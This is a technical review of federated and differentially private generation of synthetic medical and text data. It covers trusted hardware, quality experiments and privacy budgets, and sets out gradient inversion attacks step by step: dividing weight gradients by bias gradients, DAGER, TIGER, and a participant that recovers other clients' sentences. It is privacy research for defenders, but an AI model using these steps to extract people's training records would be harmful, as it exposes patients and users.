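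A program that keeps a privacy budget needs a reliable record of what it has already released, and TEEs have a weakness in keeping one. When a TEE shuts down, it has to store its state outside the protected region. The operator cannot read or alter the encrypted state but can replace it with an old copy. If that copy has no record of round 200's release, the program releases the round again with fresh noise, and after enough repetitions the operator can average the noise away. In Google's system, the key service therefore stores the state and the decryption keys together in several TEEs, so wiping either the state or the keys destroys both. If a training run that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may resume from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier. Takagi and Hasegawa propose that randomly chosen phones check the state before each round, which leaves a cheating coordinator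 about a one in 100 million chance of success.

The whole guarantee assumes that the manufacturer is honest and does not collude with the operator, and that the hardware works as intended, which attacks on several generations of TEEs have called into question. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the size of encrypted files, computation time and memory access patterns. For example, if a program takes longer for patients with many diagnoses, its running time may reveal something about a patient even if nobody can open that patient's file.

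Fake participants do much less damage when the TEE adds the noise. An operator can still fill the dataset with fake phones until only one is real, but cannot make the program add less noise. The definition of DP already assumes an attacker who knows every record except one, so the privacy budget accounts for this attack.

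## Experiments on the quality of generators trained across sites

Researchers usually test the quality of a generator's records by training the same model twice, once on pooled records and once across several sites, and comparing what the two versions produce. These tests are needed because a privacy guarantee does not ensure quality. Most of the experiments simulate the sites by dividing up records that the researchers already hold.

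The early work used GANs, which train a generator against a critic. Ponomareva and colleagues describe federated GANs from 2020 that helped engineers debug applications whose data they could not see. *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Health Records Using a Federated GAN* (Weldon, Ward and Brophy, 2021) used records of 46,520 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, with a yes or no for each of 1,071 diagnoses. The researchers trained a GAN on all the patients, then divided the patients among two, three and five simulated hospitals and trained it again.

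For each diagnosis, they compared the share of real patients who had it with the share of synthetic patients who did. The typical error was 1.54 percentage points with pooled records, 1.61 with two hospitals, 1.69 with three and 1.74 with five, an increase they considered negligible. They also mixed 20 real patients with 20 from the GAN trained on pooled records and 20 from the GAN trained across two hospitals, and asked an intensive-care doctor, an intensive-care nurse and a pathologist to rate how plausible each one was. The ratings were about the same for all three groups.

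The error treats each diagnosis separately, so a program that drew every diagnosis independently at the right frequency would score perfectly, even if it produced pregnant patients with prostate cancer. The clinicians would have noticed such patients, but there were only three clinicians and they saw only 40 synthetic records. In the published pseudo-code, the hospitals also train a single model in turn, each continuing where the previous one stopped, without the averaging used in federated averaging. The GAN also produced certain types of patient over and over, a common fault known as mode collapse. A different training method gave more varied but less realistic patients, so Weldon and colleagues stayed with the original.

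### One brain-scan model, trained both ways

A generator can make every record look real and still leave out much of the population, so it helps to measure realism and variety separately. Shaji, Kurian and colleagues (2026) did this for MRI scans of healthy brains and brains with Alzheimer's disease in *Federated Training Performs as Well as Centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion*. They used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Because 3D scans are large, they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each scan into fewer numbers and then restores it, and ran the diffusion on the compressed version.

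Shaji and colleagues divided 7,321 labelled training scans from two research collections into five sites by study phase or scanner manufacturer. They trained the diffusion model by federated averaging, with one pass over each site's own scans per round. After 2,000 rounds, they compared it with an identical model trained for 2,000 passes over the pooled scans. Each model generated 1,500 scans of healthy brains and 1,500 of brains with Alzheimer's.

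| | Federated | Pooled | Real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real scans (FID × 10⁻³, lower is closer) | 1.143 | 1.843 | 0.0156 |
| Recognisable diagnosis (AUC, higher is clearer) | 0.934 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| Similarity among healthy brains (MS-SSIM, higher is more alike) | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.896 |
| Similarity among Alzheimer's brains (MS-SSIM) | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.890 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A network trained on medical images turns each scan into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. For each set one computes the average $\mu$ of these numbers and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together, and then

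$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The squared distance measures how far apart the averages are, and the trace term measures how differently the two sets vary around them. The federated scans were closer to real scans that neither model had trained on, with a distance of 1.14 against 1.84 for the other model's. Neither set was very close, though. A random draw of real training scans scored 0.0156, and the federated model's distance was more than 70 times larger. The averages accounted for 90% to 95% of the distance for both models, so Shaji and colleagues suspect a shared shift, perhaps from the autoencoder.

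For the second measure, they trained a classifier on real scans to distinguish Alzheimer's from healthy brains, then tested it on generated scans. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random Alzheimer's scan a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was slightly higher on generated scans than on real ones, but this does not make them better scans, because real patients include borderline cases that are harder to classify. The classifier recognised 94% of the generated healthy brains as healthy, compared with 85% of the real ones.

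MS-SSIM compares the structure of two scans at several levels of detail and equals 1 if they are identical. Its average over every pair in a set measures how similar the scans are. Scans of real healthy brains averaged 0.896. Scans from the pooled model averaged 0.009 higher and those from the federated model 0.022 higher, so by this measure the federated model's scans lost more than twice as much variety.

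This loss may partly explain the better FID. A generator that produces mostly typical brains ends up near the middle of the real distribution, and nearly all of the FID here came from the distance between averages. Shaji and colleagues also make this point. Different amounts of training could be another reason. With ten scans per graphics processor, the pooled run took about 46 steps per pass through the data on 16 processors, while each site took between 53 and 87 steps per round on two. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

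Shaji and colleagues report neither differential privacy nor an attack test, so their results measure only quality. A generator that copied its training scans would have scored about as well as the real scans in the table, and so would have beaten both models on FID and variety.

### Why differing data pulls models apart

Suppose two equally large hospitals train a model with a single parameter $w$. Hospital A's error is $\frac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. Hospital B's error is $\frac{9}{2}(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 10$ and rises nine times as steeply. Training on pooled records minimises the sum of the two errors, so it ends where the derivative of that sum, $w + 9(w - 10)$, is zero, at $w = 9$.

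If each hospital instead trains its own copy to the end, A reaches 0 and B reaches 10, and the average is 5. The next round starts at 5 and ends at 5 again, so more rounds don't help. If both hospitals took one small step per round, the average of their steps would follow the gradient of the sum, and the model would reach 9. The error comes from the hospitals having different data and taking many local steps. With identical data, both hospitals would have the same best value and the average would be right.

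Something similar seems to happen to generators, even though they have millions of parameters. Shaji and colleagues suspect that averaging pulled their model towards the anatomy shared by all five sites, which would explain the missing atypical brains. Their sites were also fairly alike, since the researchers had processed all the scans in the same way.

One remedy is to average after every step. *Federated Flow Matching* (Wang, Selim and colleagues, 2025) does this with flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves points of random noise along paths until they become images. The model learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ at a point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ on the straight line between a noise point $x_0$ and the image $x_1$ paired with it.

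The pairing affects how quickly the finished model can generate. If training pairs noise and images at random, the lines between pairs cross, the model learns the average of the conflicting directions at each crossing, and its paths bend. Following a bent path accurately takes many small steps, each requiring another run of the network. Pairing noise points with images by optimal transport, which minimises the total squared distance between them, makes the paths straighter.

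Random pairing is easy to do across sites, because averaging the sites' gradients after each step amounts to training on pooled data. Optimal pairing is harder, because the best partner for a noise point may be an image at another hospital. Wang and colleagues tried letting each site pair only its own images, and alternatively training a shared second network that guides the pairing at all sites. They divided CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, very unevenly among three simulated sites and measured the FID, which is on a different scale from the one for brain scans:

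| Steps per image | Random pairing | Pairing within each site | Shared pairing network | Pooled data, optimal pairing in small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.57 | 30.16 | 24.97 | 28.60 |
| 20 | 7.82 | 8.05 | 7.52 | 8.09 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 4.50 | 8.07 | 4.55 |

With 100 steps, random pairing across sites was about as good as training on pooled data. The shared network was best with only three steps, but its approximation errors added up over longer runs. At 20 steps, pairing within each site was clearly better than random pairing when the sites' data differed less (7.76 against 9.37), but not when the data differed more.

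Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far pairing within each site can be from the ideal. The bound is a constant times $\sum_i \lambda_i d_i^{2/15}$, where $d_i$ is the distance between site $i$'s data and the combined data from all sites, and $\lambda_i$ is the site's weight. They describe the gap as proportional to the distance, but halving all the distances lowers the bound by only 9% because the exponent is small. The bound grows as sites differ more, but this doesn't prove that the gap does.

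Averaging after every step requires a lot of communication. Some of these models trained for 160,000 steps, with an exchange with every site at each step, whereas the diffusion model of brain scans took 2,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues write that the method provides privacy guarantees because the sites send only gradients. But sending only gradients does not provide the guarantees of differential privacy or secure aggregation, and a gradient from one small batch depends on only a few images.

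### Sending synthetic data in place of weights

In *ALIGN-FL*, Gulati, Groß and Wunder (2025) split handwritten digits among five clients so that no two had a digit in common, with 0 and 1 going to one client, 2 and 3 to another, and so on. Each client trained its own variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can generate new images. It kept the encoder, which compresses images, and sent the coordinator only the decoder, which turns compressed codes back into images. The coordinator generated synthetic digits with all five decoders and trained a new model on the mixture.

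This model had an FID of 81.91, and a simple classifier built on top of it recognised 74% of digits, compared with 148.70 and 44% for federated averaging. The coordinator can treat the synthetic digits as one dataset, so it does not have to average networks that have learned different things. The clients' networks can also have different designs.

The decoder still carries information about its training data. Gulati and colleagues hid a few images of clothes among one client's images of digits, to stand in for unusual and therefore sensitive records. Without privacy protection, the system reproduced the clothes.

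Quality can fall even when researchers split the data evenly, so differences between sites cannot fully explain the loss. A 2025 simulation used records of 1,540 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, with 12 variables per patient. It compared a GAN and a diffusion model for tables on pooled records and across 3, 5, 7 and 10 simulated hospitals. It split the patients evenly in one scenario, very unevenly in another and partly by age in a third.

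With an even split, the federated GANs reproduced each variable on its own nearly as well as the pooled GAN did. The Hellinger distance between real and synthetic values, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1, averaged 0.223 for the pooled GAN and between 0.220 and 0.229 for the federated ones. The federated GANs reproduced the relationships between variables less well. The similarity between the real and synthetic correlation tables, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.930 to about 0.845. A classifier trained to tell synthetic patients from real ones reached an AUC of 0.80 for the pooled GAN and about 0.95 or more for the federated ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Weldon and colleagues compared one diagnosis at a time, which would have missed most of this decline.

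The uneven splits did similar damage to the GAN, with no clear trend by number of hospitals. The diffusion model's correlation score was erratic. It was 0.866 on pooled records, and with an even split it was 0.854 for three hospitals, 0.674 for five, 0.873 for seven and 0.645 for ten. With the split by age it never exceeded 0.613. Real hospitals might do worse, because the simulation used the whole dataset to decide how to encode each variable before dividing up the patients.

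This result is very different from the one for brain scans. The leukaemia experiment had about a fifth as many training records, a different kind of data and different models, and the two studies are not enough to determine which of these differences mattered.

### What the noise costs

Some statistics can be computed exactly even when the data are spread over many sites. Shaji and colleagues needed the standard deviation of all the compressed scans, so each site sent a count, a sum and a sum of squares, and the server computed the same value it would have got from pooled data. Federation doesn't reduce the quality of a generator that needs only such totals, and the DP noise has to be added only once.

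Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, built an image generator on this principle:

1. Each client runs its images through a publicly available autoencoder, which turns each image into 128 numbers, and scales down any result that exceeds a length limit.
2. For each class of image, the client adds up these vectors and also the products of every pair of their entries, counts the images, and sends the totals through secure aggregation.
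3. The server adds Gaussian noise to the combined totals and calculates an average and a covariance for each class.
4. The server draws new vectors from a bell curve with that average and covariance, and the autoencoder turns them into synthetic images.

The whole process takes one round, and a client with ten classes uploads about 330 kilobytes. Hoefler and colleagues evaluated the synthetic images by training a classifier only on them and testing it on real ones. On a set of photographs with ten classes, its accuracy was about 25% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 62% at $\varepsilon = 10$, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Accuracy was about 65% with pooled data and no DP, and guessing would give 10%. Compared with that 65%, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 10$, but by about 40 points at $\varepsilon = 1$, the kind of budget that specialists call strong.

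Representing each image in more detail, with 512 numbers instead of 128, lowered accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$ from 61% to 39%, because each additional number adds its own noise.

Hoefler and colleagues also compared their method with a diffusion model that had learned from public photographs and then continued training with DP on the private images. All the results in this table have the same budget, $\varepsilon = 10$:

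| Classifier accuracy on real images | Diffusion model, pooled data | Diffusion model, 20 clients | Noisy class totals, 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 84.6% | 31.6% | 80.7% |
| Blood cells | 80.1% | 19.8% | 74.8% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 58.4% | 22.2% | 61.1% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 35.2% | 9.2% | 29.3% |

The diffusion model is the better generator on three of the four datasets when one party has all the images, but its quality collapses when 20 clients divide them. Each client trained its own diffusion model alone, on about 475 images for the ten-class photographs, and added enough noise to protect that small set. The clients then pooled only their synthetic images. The experiment therefore doesn't test federated averaging with DP. Averaging the clients' updates and adding noise once to the result would probably have done better.

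The privacy guarantee of Hoefler and colleagues treats class labels as public and hides only which image somebody contributed within a class. If the classes are diagnoses, it doesn't hide that a patient has leukaemia. They outline an extension that would also protect the class. The server also sees the exact totals before it adds the noise.

Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026), in *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, removed that trusted server for another kind of data, the activity of genes in tumours. Their generator sorts the values for each gene into four bins, counts how many patients with each type of cancer fall into each bin, adds noise to the counts and draws synthetic patients that fit the noisy counts, without using a neural network. The hospitals split their data into secret shares for three servers, which sort, count and add noise by multiparty computation, so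 no server sees a patient's values.

They tested this on 4,323 tumour samples from ten types of tissue, with 979 genes each. At $\varepsilon = 10$, a classifier trained on the synthetic patients correctly identified the tissue type of 95.4% of real samples. When one trusted party held all the data, the same generator with the same privacy budget reached 95.8%. The number of hospitals makes no difference, since the servers always work on the combined data.

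The three servers needed seven minutes if all of them followed the protocol, and nearly six hours with protection against one that cheats. They ran on one machine, so a real network would add delays. Filienko and colleagues estimate that the full set of more than 20,000 human genes would take six days with protection against cheating.

The method has a privacy weakness that the accuracy results don't reflect. To turn bins back into gene activity, the servers also publish the exact average of each bin, and the DP guarantee doesn't cover these averages. Anyone who knows the values of all but one patient in a bin can calculate the missing value. The $\varepsilon$ of 10 therefore applies to the counts but not to the averages. Filienko and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which comes from the centralised method.

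The other limitation is that the counts relate each gene to the type of cancer but not to other genes. Genes therefore vary independently among synthetic patients with the same cancer, even if they rise and fall together in real tumours of that type. A classifier that only has to recognise the tissue may not need information about how genes vary together.

### Letting private texts vote

For text, the best generators are large language models, which are too big for most participants to train. Private Evolution avoids training altogether. Private texts help to choose among texts that a language model has written without seeing them. In the version for text that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, the process goes like this:

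1. A language model writes a pool of candidate texts from a prompt, such as a request for restaurant reviews.
2. An embedding model turns every text, private or synthetic, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. Each private text votes for the candidate nearest to it.
4. The system adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the most votes.
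5. The language model rewrites the winners in several ways, and the variants join them in the pool for the next vote.

Voting uses little of the privacy budget because one private text can change the counts by only one vote. If 1,000 patients contribute one letter each and every count gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20, one round uses $\rho = 1/(2 \cdot 20^2) = 0.00125$. Ten rounds use 0.0125, which is $\varepsilon \approx 1.1$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. A candidate with 300 votes is easy to distinguish from noise of that size.

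PrE-Text (2024) is a federated version of Private Evolution. The coordinator sends candidate texts to the participants' devices, which return only votes, and the combined counts decide which candidates go into the next round. POPri (2025) also uses the votes to improve the language model. It pairs texts from the same prompt that got different numbers of votes, and the model learns to write more like the one with more votes. Unlike Private Evolution, this requires access to the model's parameters.

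The choice between voting and training depends mainly on the amount of data. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend Private Evolution for fewer than about 5,000 texts or for budgets below $\varepsilon = 1$, and consider it the only option with fewer than 1,000 texts. With more than 10,000 texts and $\varepsilon$ around 10, they recommend training the language model on the private texts with DP. In practice, Private Evolution is suited to producing at most as many synthetic texts as there are private ones, a limit that trained models don't have.

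Its main weakness is that voting can only select from texts the language model can write. If the model knows little about a field, no candidate will be close to the private texts. Somebody also has to write the prompts, and the researchers who tested the method on restaurant reviews knew the categories and star ratings of the real reviews. It isn't clear how anyone would learn the same kind of thing about hospital letters that nobody is allowed to read. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, synthetic text from such methods often misses details of the field and is less useful than text from a model trained with DP on the real data.

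Researchers have therefore started to combine the two. In one approach, participants use DP to train a language model with fewer than 10 million parameters, and the coordinator uses this model to filter the output of a large public model. Another approach trains a model with 140 million parameters on the private texts and guides it with noisy statistics about their topics.

### Who loses most

If ten of the 1,000 patients in the voting example have a rare complication, the candidate that describes it gets ten votes. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 can easily turn that count into −15 or 35, so the complication may disappear from the synthetic letters even though they represent common conditions well.

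The method of Hoefler and colleagues puts small groups at the same disadvantage, because the noise on a class average is inversely proportional to the number of images in the class. A class with 50 images gets 20 times as much noise as one with 1,000.

When training uses noisy gradients, clipping adds to the problem. Unusual records tend to produce large gradients because the model predicts them badly, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. In the digit experiment, DP made the system replace the hidden pictures of clothes with typical digits. This is the intended protection, but a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses could disappear from the generated data in the same way. DP also made the ordinary digits worse. The FID rose from 81.91 to 174.01, which is worse than federated averaging without DP, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 52%.

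Gulati and colleagues hoped to limit the damage by adding noise only to the decoder, the part that leaves the client. GS-WGAN successfully uses a similar approach, adding noise only to the gradients that train the generator, but an autoencoder's encoder and decoder learn together. The decoder could not produce coherent images of the sensitive data, but the full model still produced traces of the hidden pictures. A gentler method, which limits how sharply the decoder's output can change, also turned the clothes into digits and kept the FID at 98.46, but nobody has connected it to a formal DP guarantee.

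Synthetic text shows a similar bias. Ponomareva and colleagues report that models trained with DP tend to generate texts shorter than the real ones, and they suspect this is because DP affects different kinds of records unevenly.

Small patient groups gain the most when more sites take part. If 20 hospitals each have ten patients with the same complication, the candidate representing it gets 200 votes instead of the ten it would get from one hospital, and the noise stays the same. When Hoefler and colleagues let only two of their 20 clients take part, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$ dropped from about 62% to just over 48%.

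## Experiments that recover records from shared model updates

A gradient can contain the record itself, and in the simplest case a division is enough to recover it. Sending only gradients therefore may not keep a site's images private, although Wang and colleagues wrote that it does. Researchers call recovering records this way gradient inversion. Whether it works depends largely on the type of model and on how many records went into the update.

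### Dividing a record out of a gradient

Most neural networks contain linear layers. Each neuron in a linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and then adds one more parameter, the bias. For a record with two entries, the result is $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Suppose the record is (3, 5) and the training error rises by 0.2 per unit increase in $z$. A small increase in $w_1$ raises $z$ by three times as much, so the gradient for $w_1$ is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The gradient for $w_2$ is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the gradient for the bias is 0.2.

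A coordinator that receives 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2 can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient and get 3 and 5, which is the whole record. If $c$ is the sensitivity of the error to $z$ (0.2 in the example), then

$$\frac{\partial \ell/\partial w}{\partial \ell/\partial b} = \frac{c\,x}{c} = x$$

Averaging over several records usually hides each one. Suppose a second patient's record is (7, 1), and a neuron has a sensitivity of 0.1 to the first record and 0.3 to the second. The gradients add up to 2.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing the first two by the third gives (6, 2), a mixture of one quarter of the first record and three quarters of the second. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them would give the same result, because the number of records cancels in the division. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that the shares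 in such a mixture always add up to one, and they use this to narrow the search for the original records.

The mixing fails when a neuron responds to only one record. Many networks follow a linear layer with the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero, so a record that gives a neuron a negative result contributes nothing to that neuron's gradients. If some other neuron responds only to the first patient, the same division for that neuron gives (3, 5) exactly. The attacker can then calculate what this record contributed to the mixed neuron's gradients, namely 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and subtract it. This leaves 2.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and dividing again gives (7, 1).

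Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeat this subtraction until no neuron isolates a further record. To calculate a record's contribution they need its label, so they try every possible label and keep the one that reproduces the gradient. The attack therefore recovers labels as well, which in a hospital might be diagnoses. They tested it on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and random starting weights. An honest-but-curious coordinator recovered these shares of the records from a single gradient:

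| Records in the batch | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| Phone motion-sensor readings | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A dishonest coordinator can recover more records by changing the model's biases before sending it out, so that each neuron responds to only a few records. A coordinator that used a sample of similar data to set the biases recovered every sensor reading from batches of up to 512.

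Unusual records leak first because they activate neurons that few other records activate. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 61 before it stalled, starting with the most atypical. If updates are shared without noise, a patient with a rare combination of illnesses would probably be more exposed than the others. DP tends to erase the same kind of patient from a generator's output.

The attack requires that the network begin with a linear layer and ReLU, and that the update be computed from one batch in one step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging, with its many local steps, to future work.

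### Searching for a record that fits

For networks that do not allow this division, Zhu, Liu and Han proposed a more general attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The coordinator starts with random noise as its guess at the record, calculates the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the real one. In symbols, it looks for

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\nabla \ell(x), \nabla \ell(x^*)\big)$$

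where $x^*$ is the real record and $d$ measures how far apart two gradients are. The attacker has to know the model's parameters, which a coordinator does, and has to see one participant's own gradient, which secure aggregation would hide. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that the 2019 experiments used simple networks.

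In 2020, Geiping and colleagues extended the method to larger images and deeper networks. They compared the directions of the two gradients and favoured smooth guesses, assuming that the record looks like a natural image. More recent attacks use generative models to propose plausible images or combine information leaked over several training rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

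The attack also works on image generators. *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (2024) reports recovering high-resolution images when the coordinator knew the random noise the participant used in training. Without that knowledge, the attack still recovered 32 × 32 pixel images, which are far smaller than a medical scan.

Text is harder to recover because an attacker cannot adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, point out that earlier text attacks usually assumed that the attacker knew the labels and the exact length of each text, and that the participant had turned off dropout, a common training technique that randomly disables neurons. Their attack estimates which neurons were disabled and doesn't need the lengths. It recovered up to 92.9% of the training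 text.

DAGER (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) checks each token in the vocabulary directly instead of searching for a matching gradient. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The gradient of certain layers is a combination of the lists for the tokens in the batch. If each list had three numbers and the batch had two tokens, the gradient would reveal a plane in three-dimensional space that contains both. A wrong token rarely lies exactly in that plane, so the attacker can keep only the tokens that lie in it.

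With three tokens, the plane expands to the whole space, so every word passes the test. DAGER can recover up to 128 sentences, but it fails once the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, which is 768 in some small models and 4,096 in a model with 6 billion parameters. It also assumes an honest coordinator that sees one participant's gradient with almost no rounding or noise.

### Bigger batches and noisier gradients

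Two attacks from 2026 relax these conditions. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) deals with batches in which many texts overlap. It generates many candidate sentences, calculates the gradient of each, and picks the few whose gradients add up to the observed one. With four film reviews in a batch, DAGER returned one review twice and missed another, while SOMP found both. SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, but Li and Li measured how similar that text was to the original, so it was not necessarily correct word for word. They tested the attack on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

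Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replace DAGER's yes-or-no test with a distance. The attacker starts with a random list of numbers for each token, moves it gradually closer to the space that the gradient reveals, and finally looks up the nearest real word. A little noise no longer ruins the result, because the attacker only needs to get close. They tested both attacks on a model with 4 billion parameters and passages of 16 tokens from Wikipedia, and added random noise to each entry of the gradient. This table gives the overlap between recovered and real tokens, where 100 is perfect:

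| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, one text | TIGER, one text | TIGER, eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

None of these noise levels noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on a question-answering task, which fell only when the noise exceeded 0.01. Noise weak enough to preserve accuracy may therefore fail to protect the text. Models that read a whole text at once, rather than from left to right, were less exposed. For one text of 16 tokens, the smallest amount of noise cut TIGER's score from 90.8 to 48.1.

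### The attacker as an ordinary participant

All the attackers so far were coordinators, and secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from them. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that another participant can recover text from the combined update. Each participant receives the shared model before and after a round. The difference between the two, divided by the step size, is the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ participants. Like the colluding hospitals in the earlier example, the attacker subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the average of the others:

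$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

The attacker then works through these steps:

1. It finds out which tokens the others used. The model has a table with one row per token, and in the models that the researchers mainly studied, a row has a gradient only if its token occurred in the training text. In one test, this step found 866 of 921 tokens and no wrong ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens, preferring continuations that fit the gradient of the model's output layer and read fluently.
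3. It calculates the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether $R$ contains it, at a consistent strength, for at least three tokens, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from $R$ and starts again with the remainder, as in the example with the two patients.

In the standard test, four other participants each trained on 32 sentences from film reviews, with at most 16 tokens per sentence. The attack found 51 of the 128 sentences in its first pass and another 49 in seven more passes, and all 100 were exactly right. When the researchers switched off the comparison with the gradient in step 2, the attack found nothing, so the sentences did not come from the language model alone.

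The best result above DAGER's limit was word-for-word recovery of 80.2% of sentences, from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. In the main set of tests, the ratio is exactly four only with a 6-billion-parameter model and 16 other participants, each with 64 sentences. DAGER, SOMP and an older attack recovered no complete sentence in any of the tests. The comparison somewhat understates DAGER's performance, because DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence and so fails any test of exact recovery.

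The attack also takes little compute. On one graphics processor, it recovered at least 90.6% of 32 short sentences in about a minute or less, and at least 84.4% of 64 longer ones in 11 to 19 minutes. From a collection of real company emails, it recovered phone numbers, a home address and a remark about a visit to the doctor.

Secure aggregation doesn't help against this attack, because the attacker uses only the sum of the updates, and every participant needs the resulting model for the next round. Shrikanth and colleagues did not run the attack against a secure aggregation protocol, which would also round the updates to whole numbers, but a modest loss of numerical precision made no difference in their tests.

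Most tests of the attack involved 4 to 32 other participants and sentences of 8 or 16 tokens. With 32 emails in the sum, the attack recovered all of them at lengths of up to 48 tokens. At 96 tokens it recovered far fewer, and a third of the sentences it reported were wrong. It works best on models that run two parts of each layer side by side, such as Pythia and GPT-J. On GPT-2, which runs them one after the other, a reduced version of the attack reported 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, and found none in the largest sums tested. Recovery on the main models also fell towards zero as the sums grew. One reason is that the gradient adds together all the contexts in which a repeated word appeared.

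### Clipping, noise and substitute words

Shrikanth and colleagues also tested some common defences in the setting with 128 sentences. Clipping made no difference, and the attack still recovered 100, because clipping shrinks an update without changing its direction and the attacker estimates the strength of each sentence anyway. Varying the number of local training steps and the step size over 20 combinations made no difference either.

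Every tested level of Gaussian noise cut exact recovery to zero. This is encouraging, but it is not a DP guarantee, because the researchers did not combine the noise with a limit on each record's influence or calculate a privacy budget. The result applies only to this attack, while DP's limit holds for any attack, including future ones. Such a zero can be misleading, as DAGER recovered nothing even at the lowest noise level, where TIGER still scored 97.4 out of 100 on a single text.

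Recovery also dropped to zero when the coordinator processed the combined update with Adam, a common training rule that evens out the sizes of the update's entries. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attacker could adapt to Adam.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* why light defences often fail. Similar words have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, and produce similar gradients. A slightly distorted gradient therefore still leads the attacker to a word with a similar meaning. Some developers freeze the embedding table so that it produces no gradient, but attackers can use gradients from other layers, as the TIGER attack does.

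Their own defence, GHOST, replaces the words before training. For each token, it finds substitutes that the model represents with similar numbers but that have a different meaning, then chooses the combination that changes the model's internal calculations least. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and attackers who knew exactly how GHOST works did not defeat it. Models trained on the substituted text performed about as well as those trained on the original. GHOST is promising for hospital letters, but the evidence that it protects privacy comes mainly from tests against known attacks, and it was published before the attack by an ordinary participant. A generator also has to reproduce the right medical terms, which is a stricter test than writing fluently about the right topic.

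### Thousands of phones or three hospitals

A common reply to these experiments is that real systems combine updates from thousands of devices, and for phones the evidence supports this reply. If 1,000 phones each train on ten messages of 16 tokens, the sum covers 160,000 tokens, more than 200 times the hidden dimension of the smallest model that Shrikanth and colleagues attacked. Their largest sums covered about 85 times that dimension.

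The protection depends more on the number of sentences than on the number of participants. With 512 sentences in the sum, the attack recovered 43.2% when 64 participants held eight each, and 40.8% when four participants held 128 each.

Three hospitals don't have the phones' protection by default. If one of them is the attacker and the other two each train on 32 short sentences, the sum contains 64 sentences, and the attack recovered at least 84.4% of that number in the tests on small models. If the other two together train on 900 full letters of 300 tokens each in every round, the sum covers 270,000 tokens and this particular attack would probably recover nothing. Hospitals could therefore agree on a minimum number of records per update, but they would need DP to know how much protection they get.

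For images, Valadi and colleagues argue that the danger is smaller than early experiments suggested. They tested the attack on one image at a time, chose images that were easy to recover, and gave the attacker the correct label. Most modern image networks still resisted. The attack recovered the rough structure of the image from Swin-T, but produced only noise when a second image was added to the batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi reported much higher recovery rates, but their network began with a linear layer, whose input an attacker can recover by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradients.

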